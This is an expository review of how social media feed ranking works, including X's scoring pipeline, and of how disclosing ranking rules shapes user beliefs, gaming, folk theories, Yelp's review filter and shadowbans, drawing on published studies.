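# How disclosing the way social media feeds are ranked changes what users do

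## How a feed is ranked and what counts as gaming it

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts. On most of them, a ranking algorithm chooses and orders the posts separately for each person. Older feeds listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first; Twitter, now X, introduced ranking in 2016. The order matters because few people read to the end. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

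Platforms tell users some of how ranking works, in anything from a help page to source code, and users guess the rest. Viewers (people who read or watch a feed) may want to see better posts, and creators (people or organisations that post) usually want reach, so both have reason to act on what they know or guess. Because the ranking algorithm learns from their clicks, likes and posts, explaining the ranking can end up changing it.

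### From request to feed

X has published the fullest public account of what happens when someone opens a social media feed. Its For You feed mixes posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from strangers. According to X (2026), the system first loads the viewer's recent activity and list of followed accounts, then gathers candidate posts. It gets recent posts by followed accounts from one store. To find strangers' posts, a model turns the viewer and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's.

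Scoring every post for every viewer would take far too long, so engineers use a rough first cut to shrink the pool before evaluating posts more carefully. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) reports that this leaves about 500 posts on Facebook. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of a later release of X's code, gives a figure of a few thousand for X. X also filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted.

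Next, a model estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of a list of actions on each remaining post. X's description lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author, as well as four that creators don't want: tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the later release. Mosseri (2023), who runs Instagram, writes in *Instagram Ranking Explained* that it makes roughly a dozen for its main feed. The models learn to make these predictions from records of past behaviour. Narayanan summarises their task as working out how similar users engaged with similar posts.

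The platform then multiplies each probability by a ranking weight, a number that says how much that action should matter, and adds up the results:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

Actions that suggest dislike carry negative weights, so a post ranks lower when the viewer is likely to report it. The example below uses invented numbers to show the sum for one post and two viewers.

| Action | Weight | Ana's probability | Adds to her score | Ben's probability | Adds to his score |
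|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 8% | 0.08 |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Report | −200 | 0.01% | −0.02 | 0.05% | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | | **0.13** | | **−0.01** |

Ben is more likely than Ana to like the post, yet it ranks far lower in his feed. The sum doesn't include how many likes the post already has. JOPR points out that X's weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities. The popular claim that one report wipes out hundreds of likes misreads the weights as points added or subtracted for actions that have already happened.

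Past likes affect ranking indirectly, because a platform can use them as inputs to the model's predictions. Mosseri lists how many people have liked a post, and how quickly, among the signals behind Instagram's predictions. He adds that these popularity signals count for much more in Explore, the tab for discovering strangers' posts, than in the main feed. Facebook uses the number of comments on a post when it predicts whether a viewer will scroll past. Meta's *Explaining ranking* says that a post many people have responded to well will appear higher. An extra like therefore probably helps, but how much it helps differs from viewer to viewer, and nobody outside the company can work that out from the weights.

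After the sum, the platforms make a few adjustments. Facebook breaks up runs of videos. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so that one prolific creator the viewer likes does not fill the screen. It also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. X then sorts the posts, keeps the best and makes a last check for deleted, violent or spam posts. In the release that JOPR read, it keeps 50 posts and shows 35, and the other 15 replace any that the check removes.

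### Engagement stands in for something else

None of this arithmetic measures whether a post was worth seeing. A platform may want advertising revenue, users who come back, or even users who are glad they came, but it can't observe any of these when it picks the next post. It can observe engagement signals, which are the likes, replies, watch time, reports and other actions that it records and uses for ranking. The platform gets these signals for nearly every post, including the ones people skip. Narayanan calls engagement a proxy for the platform's higher goals, and *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that platforms have converged on much the same proxies, chiefly time spent on a post, completion, shares and comments. Engineers who explicitly aim for long-term goals use similar proxies. For example, the system in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*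 (2026) estimates a user's long-term value from near-term actions such as saves and long clicks.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how well engagement on Twitter reflects what users want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see others like it. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and participants did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. Yet randomised experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so time spent did not match what people said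 they wanted.

Stated wishes are a proxy too. Survey answers may predict behaviour poorly, and when Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what people said they wanted, anger and hostility fell but the feed leaned further towards opinions the person already held. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) offers a plausible reason why stated wishes and behaviour differ. It argues that signals collected in bulk mostly capture fast, reactive behaviour, so a model trained on them learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection.

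All of that can happen without anyone trying to exploit the system, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens when someone does. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The law is usually shortened to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

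Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely viewers were to click on them. A click is decent evidence of interest as long as the thumbnail shows what is in the video. Narayanan writes that clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, became ubiquitous, and YouTube switched to ranking by expected watch time. According to *Agentic AI*, it is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better. Creators could have learned what worked without an official explanation, by comparing the view counts of two thumbnails, so keeping a ranking rule secret gives only partial protection against Goodhart's law.

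### Improving, signalling, gaming

Gaming a feed means changing behaviour to raise a ranking score without improving what the score should measure. People who learn what a platform counts may instead improve what they post. For example, a creator of recipe videos who learns that the ranking counts whether viewers finish a video might cut her rambling two-minute introduction so that people reach the cooking sooner. Her score would rise because the video got better. If she kept the introduction and held back the oven temperature until the last five seconds, she would be gaming the ranking, because more viewers would finish a video that was no better and, if anything, worse.

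Suppose a vegetarian keeps getting steak videos and scrolls past them. When she learns that tapping "not interested" affects what she is shown next, she starts tapping it. She is signalling her tastes honestly, and Narayanan recommended much the same thing in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, about Twitter's 2023 release of its code. Twitter's formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time training the algorithm on what to leave out.

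The line between improvement and gaming has a formal version, from a field called strategic classification, which studies decision rules whose subjects change their features, at a cost, to get a better result. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, write Y for the quality that the decision-maker cares about and Ŷ for the rule's estimate of it. A response that raises Y is improvement. A response that changes Ŷ and leaves Y alone is gaming. For a rule f and a whole population, they compare averages:

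I(f) = average Y after people respond to f − average Y before

If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues' running example is a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who do more of it to pass the screen also become better hires. If good programmers just happen to contribute more, the extra contributions improve only the application. Contributions and skill would be correlated in both cases, so the company cannot tell from the correlation alone which case it faces. The researchers prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement requires solving a causal inference problem.

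A platform that puts a weight on comments has this problem, because comments are at best a symptom of a post's quality and don't cause it. But Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule that scores only a symptom still raises quality, because improving the quality and the symptom together takes less effort than faking the symptom alone. Whether creators write interesting posts or pick fights therefore depends on which is the easier way to get comments.

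Signalling fits this scheme badly. The vegetarian changed the platform's estimate of her tastes without changing the tastes themselves, so on a literal reading she is gaming. But her tap made the estimate more accurate, which is presumably what the platform wants. Users are no clearer about what counts as gaming. In a survey attached to a music-listening experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that nearly half of the participants said they definitely adapted their behaviour on the platforms they use to shape later recommendations, and many described this as "gaming" their algorithm.

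The argument is older among people who publish things, and it began with search engines. The sociologist Malte Ziewitz did fieldwork among British consultants in search engine optimisation, who help websites rank higher on Google. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises his study, which starts with a case that seems clear. In 2011 *The New York Times* exposed a scheme in which irrelevant pages across the web linked to the retailer JC Penney, because Google treated links as a sign of relevance. Google lowered the retailer in its results. Most of the consultants' work raises harder questions, such as whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, or whether a struggling small shop may do what a national chain may not. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad optimisation, and the consultants have to work out how their own practices fit them. Ziewitz concludes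 that designers and policymakers should stop simply dividing users into good ones and bad ones who game the system.

Even the formal definition depends on whose view of quality it uses. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "good" usually means good from the perspective of the system's operator, and they cite an argument that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over a rule that judges them, whatever the operator calls it. Feeds add a further difficulty because the operator's own aim is ambiguous. Withholding the oven temperature is gaming if the score should measure what viewers value, but if it should measure minutes spent in the app, she has done what the platform asked.

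### Who responds, and how it reaches the feed

Viewers respond with clicks, likes, watch time and buttons like "not interested", mostly to improve their own feeds. Creators respond with what they post, aiming to get into other people's feeds, often with an income at stake. Coordinated attackers use many accounts to lift or bury somebody's post. X's formula offers attackers less than they might expect because it subtracts nothing for each report. JOPR cautions that mass reporting could still affect the model's training data or the separate moderation systems.

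Coordination is not always hostile. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models groups of ordinary users who agree to give high ratings to content they would otherwise leave unrated, so that the recommender spreads it. In the model, a platform that cares only about total engagement benefits because the extra ratings count as engagement, so it would have little reason to stop them.

Whichever group responds, disclosure affects the feed by a roundabout path:

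disclosure → belief → behaviour → changed data → changed ranking

Suppose a platform announces that replies count for more than likes. Some creators conclude that they need replies and start ending their posts with questions, which viewers answer. When engineers retrain the model on data that includes these replies, it predicts more replies for posts that end in questions. Those posts then move up the feed, although nobody decided to promote them. The staff may later notice that the feed is full of pointless questions and reduce the weight on replies, much as YouTube stopped relying on clicks. Creators then have to work out what the new ranking favors.

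Disclosure can fail to produce a measurable change in behavior at any step. Most users may never see the announcement, and those who do may misread it, as people misread X's weights. Those who understand it may find replies too hard to get. If a few thousand people do change their habits, the change may be too small to detect in the records of hundreds of millions. Beliefs about ranking can also affect behavior without disclosure, because people who hear nothing from a platform still form theories about it. A fair test of disclosure therefore compares users who hold different beliefs about ranking, since all users have some.

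Outsiders can study the early steps by asking people what they believe, or by telling them a rule and recording what they click. The later steps happen inside the company, in its training data and choice of weights. Narayanan judged in 2023 that researchers were not close to fully observing and explaining these feedback loops, partly because their methods were immature and platforms gave them too little access.

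## What platforms tell users about ranking, and what users take from it

How much a disclosure changes users' beliefs depends on what it reveals and how much of it users find, understand and trust. Platforms offer seven kinds of disclosure, from a sentence on a help page to the numbers in a scoring formula.

### Seven kinds of disclosure

Platforms' general statements about ranking list the factors involved. TikTok (2023) lists viewers' interactions, such as likes, follows and comments; details of the video, such as captions and sounds; and device and account settings. On its page about the recommendation system, TikTok explains that it uses such signals to score each video. These statements don't include the weight of each factor. TikTok did give a rough order in 2020, when it said that finishing a longer video was a particularly strong sign of interest and that a viewer's language and country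 counted for less (Tubefilter, 2020).

Some platforms also explain why they show a particular post. TikTok (2022) introduced a "Why this video" note, which viewers reach by opening the share panel and tapping a question mark. Instagram now puts labels such as "From Running" directly on posts it recommends because of one of the viewer's interests.

The labels belong to Your Algorithm, a tool that displays the interests Instagram has inferred. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), viewers get an AI-generated summary of the topics behind their recommendations, and they can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. Instagram launched the tool for Reels, its short-video tab, in December 2025 and had extended it to Explore and the main feed by June 2026. TikTok's nearest equivalent, Manage Topics, lets viewers set how often they see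 just over ten broad topics, such as travel and sports (TikTok, 2025). Because the list is fixed and broad, it can't show viewers that the platform has inferred a specific interest, such as street style.

Advice to creators is usually vaguer. YouTube has long told them to think about what viewers enjoy instead of about the algorithm, which is sensible advice but almost impossible to use to game the ranking. Notices of demotion are more specific and go only to the account's owner. In late 2022, Instagram began using a page called Account Status to tell professional accounts whether something they had posted made them ineligible to be recommended to people who don't follow them. Users call it a shadowban when a platform reduces a post's visibility without telling the person who posted it.

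The last two kinds are source code and ranking weights, and X is the main example of both. The table gives the most likely uses of each kind.

| Disclosure | A viewer can | A creator can | An attacker can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking factors | decide which signals to send | see what to aim for, but not what to put first | see which actions to fake |
| Note on a single post | spot a wrong guess and correct it | view a post from another account to learn how the platform classifies it | check what a test account's behaviour has led to |
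| Inferred interests | add and remove topics | fit posts to the topic names | target people who make their lists public |
| Advice to creators | do little | avoid known mistakes | do little |
| Notice of demotion | do nothing, since only the owner sees it | edit, delete or appeal | vary a post until the notices stop |
| Source code | find out which actions count at all | check popular tips against it | look for gaps in the filters |
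| Weights | choose the strongest way to object to a post | decide which reactions to seek | choose the most valuable reaction to fake |

A disclosure meant for one group can be more useful to another. Instagram presents Your Algorithm as a tool for viewers, but Search Engine Land's *Instagram now lets users tell the algorithm what they want* treats it as news for brands, which now have a reason to give each post a clear topic. Instagram also lets people share their list of interests with followers, and scammers could read that list too.

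Demotion notices may well help attackers more than published ranking weights do. A spammer who receives a notice learns immediately that a filter caught that post. X's weights show that replies count more than likes, but an attacker who knows this still has to get a model to predict that real viewers will reply.

### How much of it appears in the apps

Few people are likely to see a disclosure that sits several menus deep. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) recorded 210 cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, meaning labels, notes, menus and settings that refer to a decision about recommendation, advertising or moderation. To qualify, a cue had to offer a reason or source, a route to more information, or something the user could do. Guo and Wei took screenshots and counted the steps needed to reach each cue. After removing repeats, they had 74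 distinct types.

They then coded every cue for design form, information content and user agency. Design form covers where the cue appears and how many steps it takes to reach. Information content covers what kind of decision the cue explains, how specifically, and whether there is a history, log or public archive to check it against. User agency covers what the user can do next, including any way to complain or appeal.

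| Cues about | Number | Visible beside the post or ad | Linked to a record | Offering a way to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |
| **All** | **210** | **18%** | **14%** | **5%** |

About half of the cues were in a post's overflow menu or an information panel, typically two steps away. Another 24% were in settings, a median of four steps away, and 9% were in documentation, a median of five steps away. Guo and Wei call this "compliance by displacement", meaning that a platform can provide an explanation but put it where few people will come across it.

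Of the cues about recommendation, 86% were rated as legible, meaning that they help a user understand what the platform did. Very few were verifiable or contestable. A TikTok note such as "You watched similar videos" is legible, but the viewer can't check it without knowing which videos it refers to.

Guo and Wei partly attribute the better figure for advertising to its more established disclosure systems, including public archives of ads. Ranking is harder to archive or to open to appeal. A feed is private and changes with every refresh, so outsiders have no common record to search. It is also unclear what an appeal would overturn, since a creator whose post came fortieth in a stranger's feed has not broken a rule or received a ruling.

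Controls had a similar gap. About 29% of all cues let users act on a piece of content, such as by hiding it, and 11% let them change a preference. But 86% of the cues with an action attached gave no indication of what it would do. For example, a user who taps "see less" under a steak video may not know whether this removes that video, everything from its creator or all cooking videos, or how long the change lasts.

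These percentages describe interface elements, not how often people encounter them. An advertising label someone sees fifty times a day can count once, the same as a help page they never open. Guo and Wei also caution that apps differ by region, device and account, so the counts are a snapshot. They report no measure of agreement between coders, which matters because whether a cue is "legible" is a subjective judgement. But the largest differences, such as 2% against 31% for ways to contest a decision, probably don't depend on a few borderline cases.

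### Whether the explanations are true

Unlike *Behind the Feed*, *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested whether a platform's explanations were accurate, in this case TikTok's "Why this video" notes. The researchers ran automated TikTok accounts, collected the notes and compared them with what the accounts had done. Some reasons were generic and always present, such as that a video was popular in the viewer's country. Others were false. For example, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment.

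An audit found that Facebook's explanations of its ad targeting were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. The audit, summarised in Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, compared Facebook's explanations with the targeting researchers had chosen for their own ad campaigns.

A wrong explanation like TikTok's could do more harm than no explanation. A viewer who believes it may stop commenting to fix her feed, which wouldn't help if her comments hadn't affected the ranking. Instagram's newer labels might be more reliable because they name a topic that the viewer can see in her list and remove. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* reports that Mosseri credits language models with making recommendation systems easier to understand. But a language model can write a fluent summary that is wrong, so the new labels need the same kind of audit.

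General advice can mislead users even when every statement in it is true. TikTok has told viewers that the best way to shape their feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared that passive approach with the explicit controls. The researchers trained TikTok accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts to test different responses from the same starting point. On some copies they skipped videos about the topic, and on others they marked those videos "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how often the topic appeared, and marking usually worked better. Viewers who follow TikTok's advice may never find the "Not Interested" option, because it appears after a long press on the video or inside the Share menu.

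In the last stage, some accounts went back to watching the topic, and many of their feeds soon filled with it again. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and treat it as a fault of the platform. But a viewer who takes up cooking again might want her feed to change this way. TikTok doesn't make clear how long "Not Interested" should last, so neither reading is obviously right.

### What people understand

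Accurate explanations help users make some judgements about a feed more than others. In an online experiment, Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, gave participants different explanations of Facebook's News Feed. Every version made people more aware of how the feed worked, and helped them decide whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. The explanations did less to help them judge whether the feed's output was correct, or its behaviour sensible and consistent. To recognise when a feed goes wrong, users would need to know what it should have shown them, and a general explanation can't provide that.

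In *This is Transparency to Me*, a study for the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Luria (2022) asked 30 casual users to sort cards by how much they wanted to know about each aspect of recommendation, and to react to extracts from real privacy policies. They cared most about what data platforms collect and infer, where else that data goes, and what they themselves can change. They had little interest in the algorithm's goals, which they assumed were to make money, or in technical explanations, which they expected not to understand. They liked concrete examples, such as being told that a post appeared because they followed a certain cosmetics brand.

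Sixteen participants returned to try mock-ups of four reports. One mock-up listed the main ways the algorithm chose posts, and below the list was a tool for changing some inputs to see what happened to the feed. Participants tended to skip the list and go straight to the tool. One was pleased that it provided "the tools I need to manipulate my feed", and another expected to play with it once.

On this evidence, few ordinary viewers would read source code or a list of weights, but they might learn about them from journalists or from creators, who have a financial reason to read them. Luria's study provides little evidence about creators, because she asked the business owners in her sample to answer as consumers. Her participants were not very worried about what the algorithm hid from them, but people who depend on reaching an audience would probably have answered differently.

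Even a reader who makes an effort may not be able to predict what the feed will do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 ways of ranking political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one rule, with no description of it, then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher. They practiced with feedback before answering further questions without it.

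The researchers expected people to predict rankings well if the rule met three conditions: it comes readily to mind, it involves a single idea, and people and the algorithm apply it in roughly the same way. Participants got 85% of predictions right for rules that met all three conditions and 54% for the others, compared with 50% for guessing. The complexity of the computation mattered little. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, as scored by a large language model, but did badly when posts were ranked by the share of their punctuation that was commas, because few people thought of commas.

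Explaining the comma rule would presumably have helped participants. The few who worked out their rule exactly made 97.5% of predictions correctly, so the hard part was finding the rule, which the platform could have explained in one sentence. Real feeds are harder to explain because they rank posts by a weighted sum of dozens of predictions about one person's behaviour, which people can't grasp as a single idea even if the weights are published. Popowski and colleagues expect people to predict many real platform algorithms poorly for this reason, though they did not test a personalised feed.

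They also found that people can predict rankings well with the wrong theory. For the posts in the study, ranking by replies, reposts or views gave the same answers as ranking by likes, so participants who thought replies mattered still scored highly when only likes counted. This mistake may not matter to a viewer, but a creator who acts on it by provoking replies may break the correlation between replies and likes that made the theory look true.

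Even people who set up a feed themselves can understand the general process without knowing exactly why a particular post appears. In *Bonsai* (2025), participants described the feed they wanted in ordinary language, and the system turned their descriptions into sources, preferences and a ranking. They could explain those steps but struggled to say exactly how a given post had reached their feed.

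### When explanations raise trust

Platforms may hope that openness will make users trust them. The best-known evidence that it can comes from Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016), a study of an online course in which students marked each other's essays and an algorithm produced the final grade. Kizilcec gave students three different amounts of information about the grading. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation, but too much information reduced their trust again. Among students whose grades met their expectations, the amount of information made no difference to trust.

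This result is weak support for a rule about feeds, although it is often shortened to the advice that a medium amount of transparency is best. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that the study had 103 students. They were divided among three levels of information and only some were disappointed, so the groups were small. A grade is also a single important result that a student has a definite expectation about, whereas viewers barely notice most of the posts in a feed. If the result does apply to feeds, it should apply mainly to people with a specific disappointment, such as a creator whose views have suddenly dropped.

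Recent work on feeds finds larger effects, but with weaker tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of a TikTok-like app. It had sliders for how much each type of personal data should count, icons showing which type lay behind each recommendation, and a diary of how the user's actions had changed the feed. On average, participants rated transparency at 2.95 for existing systems and 4.63 for the mock-up, and control at 2.77 and 4.51. However, the mock-up was a clickable design and did not rank a real feed. Two participants said that just knowing such features existed would increase their trust, even if they never used them or weren't sure that they worked.

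Trust is therefore a poor measure of how good a disclosure is. TikTok's note about comments that viewers never made could reassure them as well as a true one, as long as they didn't remember what they had done. Openness didn't always reassure people either. Five of the 19 participants felt uneasy or watched when they saw the diary, and one participant said of existing apps that understanding the algorithm's logic "did not translate into feeling in control".

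### How many people notice

Surveys mostly measure whether people know that an algorithm is at work, which is weak evidence of whether they have read anything the platform published. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, lists a 2025 survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain. In it, 42% said they did not notice that algorithms shape their feeds.

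People who know that a feed is ranked may still not notice how the ranking affects them. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on a page imitating Reddit's popular posts. Posts placed lower received about 40% less engagement, yet participants rarely gave rank as a reason for their choices. They also didn't judge the higher posts to be more relevant, more trustworthy or better.

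Some evidence suggests that the public is more active. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a consultancy's finding that 94% of regular users have taken action to manage what their feeds show them. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an action. People can also act on guesses about how ranking works. Thirteen of Wu and colleagues' 19 participants had formed their ideas about recommendation by watching the system or guessing, and nine deliberately used likes and other engagement to "train" it. Seven suspected that apps listened to their conversations.

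People say they want explanations, but they don't always look for them. In *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025), users expected explanations to clarify how platforms use their data, and wanted some control over both the explanations and the recommendations. Few of the people Wu and colleagues interviewed had explored their apps' settings. Some expected no help from the settings, two had trouble finding them, and one did not know they existed. Five could recall only generic labels such as "Recommended for you".

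Most of those 19 people were studying or working in technology, design or communication, so a typical user may well have noticed less. Official audits don't provide the missing evidence either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, found that Meta's auditors confirmed that Facebook's feed options were available and easy to reach, but overlooked how users experience them. The platforms could count how many people open a note like "Why this video" and how many then change a setting. Outsiders don't have these figures, so they have to rely on small interview studies and surveys about something else.

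## What users believe about an algorithm they cannot see

Few users read what platforms publish about ranking, but many have their own explanation of it. Researchers call these informal explanations folk theories. People piece them together from experience and hearsay, then act on them. Keeping a ranking algorithm secret therefore doesn't stop people from trying to influence it, but they rely on guesses, some of which are wrong.

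### Facebook users who discovered the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each person whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five expected to see it because they didn't know that Facebook left any posts out.

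Most of these 25 people thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too rarely. The researchers then showed them FeedVis, a tool that put everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had shown them. Seven people learned that friends they thought never posted had been posting all along. Others had not seen a friend's posts because Facebook left them out, and had wrongly concluded that the friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them.

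Twelve of the other 15 had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others, and had worked out from this that Facebook filtered the feed. The remaining three had learned of it from the news or other people. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post reached. Having many friends or years of membership made no noticeable difference to whether participants knew.

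People who knew about the filter were already trying to influence it. One avoided interacting with certain friends to see less of them. Four tried to get their posts into other people's feeds, for example by commenting on those posts themselves.

The researchers emailed all the participants two to six months later, and 30 replied. Of these, 21 said they had started trying to change what they saw. Some liked fewer posts because a like now seemed to have consequences, while others liked more posts to keep seeing a friend's posts. Three used Facebook less, including one who had stopped altogether. The figure of 21 probably overstates the effect, since there was no comparison group and the email offered "I 'like' more posts now" as a sample answer. FeedVis had shown participants what Facebook hid but not why, so any changes they made were based on their own guesses about how it chose posts.

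### Bad weeks, gossip and paid advice

A folk theory often starts with a surprise, which for a creator is typically a sudden fall in views. The cause might be a dull video, a public holiday or a change in the ranking. The creator can't tell which from the view count, so she compares notes with other creators.

Bishop (2019), in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, followed more than 30 British beauty vloggers online over three years. She also interviewed ten beauty and lifestyle vloggers and nine people who worked around them, such as talent agents. One vlogger said she and her friends message each other to ask, "are you having a terrible week too?" If the others are, they suspect YouTube, and if not, the problem is probably the video. This is a sensible test because the friends serve as a rough control group, but it can mislead them when something else, such as a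 holiday, gives them all a bad week.

Around the start of 2018, many creators suspected that YouTube no longer put every new video in subscribers' inboxes, and some collected data from their fans. The vlogger Carly Rowena polled her Instagram followers on whether one of her videos had appeared in their inboxes. Another vlogger, Rachel Levin, asked her Twitter followers for screenshots and got 41 replies. YouTube never officially confirmed the change. Bishop calls this shared theorising "algorithmic gossip" and argues that researchers should take it seriously as evidence. It can reveal things that one creator could not see, but fans who answer a poll are more attentive than most subscribers.

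Creators can also pay for theories about the algorithm. The Internet Creators Guild, a nonprofit that charged its members $75 to $500 a year, sent them a log of platform changes that other members thought they had noticed. *Algorithmic experts* (Bishop, 2020) describes self-styled experts who build careers on selling YouTube creators theories about what gets videos seen. These experts present themselves as YouTube's adversaries, but they would have less to sell if YouTube explained its ranking better. *Learning the algorithm* (2026) reports that creators still put extensive effort into working out what YouTube rewards.

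Users also have to revise their theories when platforms change. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, studied 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks. None used social media professionally, but they had strong reasons to care who saw their posts. How they adapted to a change depended on how sophisticated their theories were and on their existing relationship with the platform, including its perceived "spirit", DeVito's term for roughly what they thought it stood for. A user who thinks a platform is hostile to people like her will presumably read a drop in likes as punishment, where someone else would see a glitch. DeVito chose to count imagined changes as well as real ones because users adapt to both.

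### Gaming a secret filter

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, uses a filter that looks for fake or unreliable reviews, moves them to a separate page and leaves them out of the business's rating. Yelp kept the filter secret partly to prevent gaming. *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) found that Yelp also hid the filter's effect from reviewers by showing them their own filtered reviews in the normal place while they were logged in.

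The researchers analysed 458 forum posts that 242 Yelp users wrote between 2010 and 2017, and interviewed 15 other users. In total, 87 of these users tried to work out the filter's rules. The table shows their main theories and the remedy that follows from each.

| Supposed reason for filtering a review | People who suggested it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has written few reviews | 41 | Write more |
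| The reviewer has few friends on Yelp | 26 | Add friends |
| The profile is incomplete | 24 | Fill it in and add a photo |
| The review is all praise or all complaint | 24 | Sound more moderate |
| The review lacks detail | 15 | Describe more, add pictures |
| The reviewer gives or gets few votes | 14 | Ask other users for votes |
| The review is short | 11 | Write at greater length |

Adding detail may make a review more useful, but adding friends or asking for votes does not, so a reviewer who does either to escape the filter is gaming it. Keeping the filter secret didn't stop users from adding detail or gaming, though it may have made gaming less successful. Users kept finding exceptions to their theories about the filter, and one who had already included photos of his meal asked whether Yelp wanted his DNA. Secrecy probably hampers honest reviewers more than professional fakers, who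 can test theories on dozens of accounts.

It also allowed for the more damaging belief that Yelp was manipulating the filter to sell ads. Business owners said that good reviews disappeared after they refused to buy advertising, and people filed nearly 700 complaints about the alleged manipulation with the US Federal Trade Commission. Courts dismissed the lawsuits, and earlier research had found no significant difference between advertisers and other businesses in the ratings of their filtered reviews. Owners who buy ads to protect their reviews are therefore probably getting no protection.

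In the interviews, Eslami and colleagues used a tool that highlighted each person's filtered reviews. Twelve of the 15 participants had not known that Yelp filtered reviews. Six then said they would write differently, and one planned to add pictures because the filtered reviews they had seen had none. Seven said they would use Yelp less or leave. The researchers did not check what anyone did later.

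### Shadowbans

Shadowbans are harder to theorise about than Yelp's filter because users can't look up whether they have been shadowbanned. A post with few views may have been demoted, or it may just be unpopular.

The belief is partly true, because platforms do demote some posts. Gillespie writes in *Do Not Recommend* (2022) that YouTube and Facebook have most clearly acknowledged reducing the reach of "borderline" content, meaning posts that come close to breaking a rule. Nicholas reports in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* that TikTok sharply reduced how often Black Lives Matter activists' videos appeared in For You feeds in 2020. Platforms also have a motive to demote posts instead of removing them, since demotion is hard to detect and therefore less risky for them (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

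Other beliefs about shadowbans rest on weak tests. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey of how people decided that a platform had shadowbanned them. The most common methods were noticing a drop in engagement (44%) and looking from a second account (42%). A second account can show that a post is missing from search, but not whether it ranks lower in other people's feeds, because the second account gets its own personalised feed. Ibrahim and Girmay also summarise research by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, who repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots. Many ordinary Twitter users who believed they were shadowbanned were therefore probably wrong, at least about the kinds of shadowban that outsiders can detect.

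Platforms could have settled many of these cases, but they tended to deny shadowbanning and blame glitches, unengaging posts or chance. In 2020 Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?* explains that such denials typically rely on the word's original meaning from 2001, although users now mean demotion by an algorithm.

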